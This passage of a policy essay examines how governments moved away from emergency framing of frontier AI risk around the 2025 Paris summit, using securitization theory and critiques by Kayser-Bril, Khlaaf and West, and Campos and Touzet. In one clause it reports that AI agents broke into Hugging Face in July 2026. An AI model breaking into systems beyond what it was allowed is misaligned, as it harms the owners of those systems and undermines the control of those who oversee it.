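NATO's policy shows displacement more clearly. In 2024 the alliance included the risks of misuse in its revised AI strategy, and in the same month it planned a program to adopt new technology faster. In the summary it published in 2025, NATO aimed to put technology into use within 24 months and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of innovation. It had deliberately accepted more risk in exchange for speed, but only in buying and using equipment, and had not reached a conclusion about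 the dangers of frontier AI.

The work on thresholds that began in Seoul looks more like the lapsed accord, since no government publicly explained why it had stopped. Each summit had a new host, so the work could end without anyone refusing to continue it. Behnke's idea that an issue fades when people stop talking about it fits this episode well, but it is a poor fit for Vance's speech and the French slogans, because those speakers talked about the fear in order to belittle it.

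However, the lack of a recorded decision is ambiguous evidence, because officials would have left no explanation whether they had forgotten the thresholds or agreed in private to drop them. The French government's known views make a private decision quite possible. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and jointly led the Seoul one, so its failure to keep the work on thresholds going is more puzzling and may be better evidence of neglect.

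### Records that could settle it

Drafts of the Paris statement would help most in answering this question, because the approved text doesn't show what governments removed. If one delegation struck a paragraph on catastrophic risk from an early draft, the omission was deliberate and attributable to that delegation. If the first French draft had no such paragraph and nobody asked for one, responsibility would be more widely shared. Negotiators could also confirm or deny the report that the United States insisted on leaving out existential risk.

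For France, the most useful documents would be Macron's instructions to Bouverot, early versions of the program and her team's correspondence with the companies about their safety frameworks. A message canceling the review would show when somebody made that decision, and perhaps why. Papers on the World AI Organization would show whether France dropped the idea on its own or after other governments objected.

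In the United States, historians would want the advice behind Trump's list of revocations and the reviews in which agencies decided which of Biden's AI measures to keep. If agencies considered loss of control in those reviews and rejected it as a concern, the case that the change was a side effect becomes much weaker. Drafts of the 2026 order and a record of the calls before May 21 would show what Sacks and the companies asked for and how much of it they got.

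The Commission's records should include comments from its own departments on the proposed delays, notes of meetings with companies, and correspondence with the US government during trade talks. The most useful evidence would be any proposal to postpone the duties on frontier models. If officials rejected one, they protected those duties on purpose, but if nobody raised the idea, the duties may have survived only because they applied to so few companies.

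## What was gained and lost by leaving emergency politics?

The 2025 change, intended or not, gave more countries and groups a hearing on AI than the Bletchley summit had. It also interrupted governments' joint work on catastrophic risk and did little for people AI was already harming. Securitization theorists would weigh these results differently, because they disagree about what makes leaving emergency politics worthwhile.

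### Four views of desecuritization

Ole Wæver prefers less security but expects people to take responsibility for choosing whether to securitize. According to *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, he thinks no universal principle can settle when to securitize, because every political situation is unique. He criticizes theorists who avoid choosing by trying to keep all questions open. In a passage that Taureck (2006) quotes in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, he accepts that an analyst trying to reduce insecurity and violence may occasionally need "the dubious instrument of securitisation".

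In *Security and the democratic scene*, Claudia Aradau (2004) disputed the Copenhagen School's starting point, arguing that desecuritization is a political problem before it is an analytical one because people must decide what kind of politics they want. Democratic politics has universal norms and slow procedures, while exceptional politics relies on speed and excluding enemies. By that standard, dropping the language of threat achieves little if a few people still make the decisions quickly.

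Rita Taureck replied that Wæver's theory explains what security does and was never meant to say what it should do. She left moral judgment to a wider field of "securitization studies", and later became one of its main contributors under the name Rita Floyd. In *Towards a consequentialist evaluation of security* (2007), she argued that neither securitization nor desecuritization is good in itself, and that the outcome depends on the issue.

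Floyd, in *The Morality of Security*, went on to adapt just war theory, the tradition of thought about when a war is morally permissible. She explains her conditions in E-International Relations' *Interview*. Something worth protecting must face an objective threat to its existence, and the government must act for that reason. The measures must prevent more harm than they cause and have a better chance of success than milder ones. Her example is Britain's first Covid lockdown, which she considers permissible but not obligatory, because the government could have tried voluntary shielding first. If that had failed, it would have had a duty to impose the lockdown.

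Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, argues on different grounds that some people cannot securitize anything, however serious their danger. They may have no chance to speak, their words may not count as a security claim, or an audience may understand the claim and refuse it. Others, including well-meaning academics, then speak for them. In her view, securitization theory helps to marginalize these people, and its presentation as a critical approach hides this.

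### What the emergency talk cost

Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that follows automated decision-making. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives did something new by warning of a future catastrophe while politicians were discussing discrimination, false information and deepfakes. This made present problems look small and let the companies argue that only they could control their creations.

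Kayser-Bril points out that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies. He has no evidence of a coordinated plan and thinks the executives more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

European law supports Kayser-Bril's argument less well. The EU finished its AI Act after the warnings, kept the rules on hiring and lending, and added duties for the companies that had issued the warnings. He writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down the Act "a few months later". If he means the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed it more than two years after her speech, long after she had stopped talking about extinction.

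A company's motive also matters less than it might seem, because Floyd's condition about intention applies to the actors who carry out securitization, not to those who request it. A government may still have good reason to adopt emergency measures that a company requested to protect its market.

Researchers have tested part of the claim that talk of distant dangers distracts from present ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants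 remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses.

This is good evidence about readers but weak evidence about summits. Crowding out is more plausible at a two-day meeting, which has a limited number of sessions, than in public opinion, because a person can hold two worries at once. MacCarthy complains that the Seoul summit emphasized safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns".

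Emergency talk did not build lasting public support either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. This may help explain why leaders could drop the warning in Paris with so little political damage.

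### Who was in the room at Bletchley

Emergency talk also came with a short guest list. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, said about 100 people would attend because the venue was small and the organizers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The civil society groups that protested to Rishi Sunak were more concerned with who was invited than with how many. They wrote that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI", in a letter quoted in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). They also complained about a closed-door event preoccupied with "remote 'existential risks'", according to UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation that joined the protest.

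The guest list partly supports the complaint that the summit was not inclusive. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, and about 40 companies and other organizations. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, attended, as did the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, though Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists AI Now and Mozilla among those behind the protest. No trade union appears on the list. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called the summit "far from inclusive", which is fair for workers but less so for researchers who study existing harms.

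MacCarthy welcomed the chance to marginalize existential risk. He praised the British and American institutes for jointly assessing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, before the companies released them. He thought the word "safety" had made such work seem preoccupied with extinction. He also warned that it would be unfortunate if governments gave bias less priority along with existential risk.

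MacCarthy got about half of what he hoped for. The renamed institutes kept testing for cyberattacks and weapons, but the British one stopped working on bias, and the White House wanted references to diversity removed from American guidance on AI risk. Politicians who disliked the word "safety" did not distinguish the concerns he valued from the one he wanted dropped.

### Safety without numbers

Another argument for the change is that talk of catastrophe damaged ordinary safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr argued that technologists should estimate how likely a system is to hurt people, while society should decide through its democratic institutions how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths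 a year per million people.

Engineers must then show that a particular system stays within the accepted limit. On one common scale, a safety system in the lowest class may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and one in the highest class up to once in 10,000. The developer presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specified use.

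Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over both of Starr's jobs. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, when a safety case should prove that a system meets one. They also criticize developers who promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. Once "safety" meant such speculation, they argue, JD Vance could dismiss it as hand-wringing, even though the reliable power plants he wanted depend on safety engineering.

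Khlaaf and West's criticism of vague promises is convincing, particularly for the military systems that most concern them. An army that buys a targeting system should know how often it fails in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Failure rates are harder to apply to a general model that anyone can use for thousands of purposes, including cyberattacks. Khlaaf and West also treat the autonomy of such models as speculative, a view that became harder to defend after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

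Khlaaf and West's argument only partly supports what happened in Paris, because they blame lower standards on the supposed arms race with China as well as on existential risk. Governments stopped talking about extinction but kept talking about the race, which can justify lower standards just as easily. The work on thresholds that governments had begun in Seoul was also an attempt to take some of the decision about limits away from companies. When that work lapsed, companies outside the EU largely went on choosing their own limits, so the change was a loss by Khlaaf and West's standard.

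### Lost time

In a RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called the Paris summit "a setback for global AI risk management." They wrote that AI was improving quickly and that research suggested developers were far from being able to control it reliably. They expected the new investment race to increase the danger.

Campos and Touzet did not estimate how much preparation time governments would lose. Sixteen months passed between the summit and Donald Trump's order for a threshold on hacking ability, but that is an upper limit on the loss, because in that time European experts finished a code of practice, national institutes kept testing models, and California passed a law. Campos and Touzet themselves saw progress in early drafts of the European code. Governments mainly lost time for work they had to do together, such as agreeing on thresholds and checking whether companies had kept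 their promises. They might have failed at both anyway, since China had not joined the agreement on thresholds and the Trump administration disliked international rules.

Floyd's conditions help show why the loss still mattered. In 2023, nobody could establish that AI was an objective threat to human existence, so governments would have had trouble justifying emergency powers. Her reasoning about Covid suggests that they should first have tried milder measures, which in this case were tests, incident reports and agreed thresholds. The signatories in Paris let the joint work on thresholds lapse without finding out whether it would succeed.

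A government that has not prepared is more likely to use an overly broad measure later. In June 2026, American officials used export controls against two Anthropic models before they had finished their framework for testing such models. Floyd would ask whether a less harmful measure was available. She quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compared security to a fire engine that may run people down on its way to the fire. In this case a less harmful measure probably was available, since officials restored one model to trusted partners before they lifted the controls for everyone.

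Campos and Touzet also offer a precedent that partly favors the Paris organizers. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, governments' technical experts discussed civilian uses of nuclear energy. Their meetings drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a forum for governing the technology during the Cold War. A summit about AI's benefits could have worked the same way, but it would have needed the safety experts in the main program, where ministers could question them, and the organizers had put the experts' report outside it.

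### Who could act, before and after

Each side claims that the people it cares about were silenced, in Hansen's sense. The table compares what people concerned with existing harms and people concerned with loss of control could actually do.

| | Existing harms, before Paris | Existing harms, after Paris | Loss of control, after Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Some research groups at Bletchley, but no trade union | More than 500 organizations at meetings before the summit | Side events in Paris, then a briefing for EU leaders in November 2026 |
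| Publish | An open letter and a parallel program of events | No new obstacle | No new obstacle, and a government-backed scientific report |
| Legislate | EU rules on high-risk systems | Those rules postponed by at least a year | EU duties enforced and a law in California, but a bill stalled in Utah |
| Sue | National law, with an EU liability directive under discussion | National law and new EU product rules that exclude discrimination | Difficult before any harm has occurred |

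Neither group was as powerless as the women of Sierra Leone, because both could hold meetings near the summits, although the host governments chose the main agendas. In 2023, people worried about existing harms had AI Fringe, a week of events across Britain that gave historically underrepresented communities a platform alongside the Bletchley summit. Once the agenda changed in Paris, people worried about loss of control met in hotel conference rooms there.

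Bertrand's distinctions describe these exclusions more precisely than the word "silencing" does. Trade unions had no chance to speak inside the Bletchley summit. In Paris, scientists could speak about loss of control, but the banners about science fiction encouraged delegates not to treat what they said as a serious warning. The White House understood the Utah bill and opposed it.

Attendance at the Paris summit was a poor guide to influence. People concerned with loss of control lost their place on the main program but did better with legislators, while people concerned with existing harms gained places at the summit but lost ground in European law. Those legal setbacks had more to do with business complaints about regulation than with the end of emergency talk. But they count against the expectation that attention would move from extinction to discrimination once leaders stopped discussing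 extinction, since much of it went to investment instead.

Aradau's question about the kind of politics also has a mixed answer. Legislators in California and Brussels handled catastrophic risk through slow procedures that opponents could influence, while Emmanuel Macron promised investors speed at the summit. In Washington, speed and secrecy returned together in 2026. People worried about biased AI and people worried about losing control of it would both want to know whether the American testing framework covers anything except hacking, but neither group can read it.
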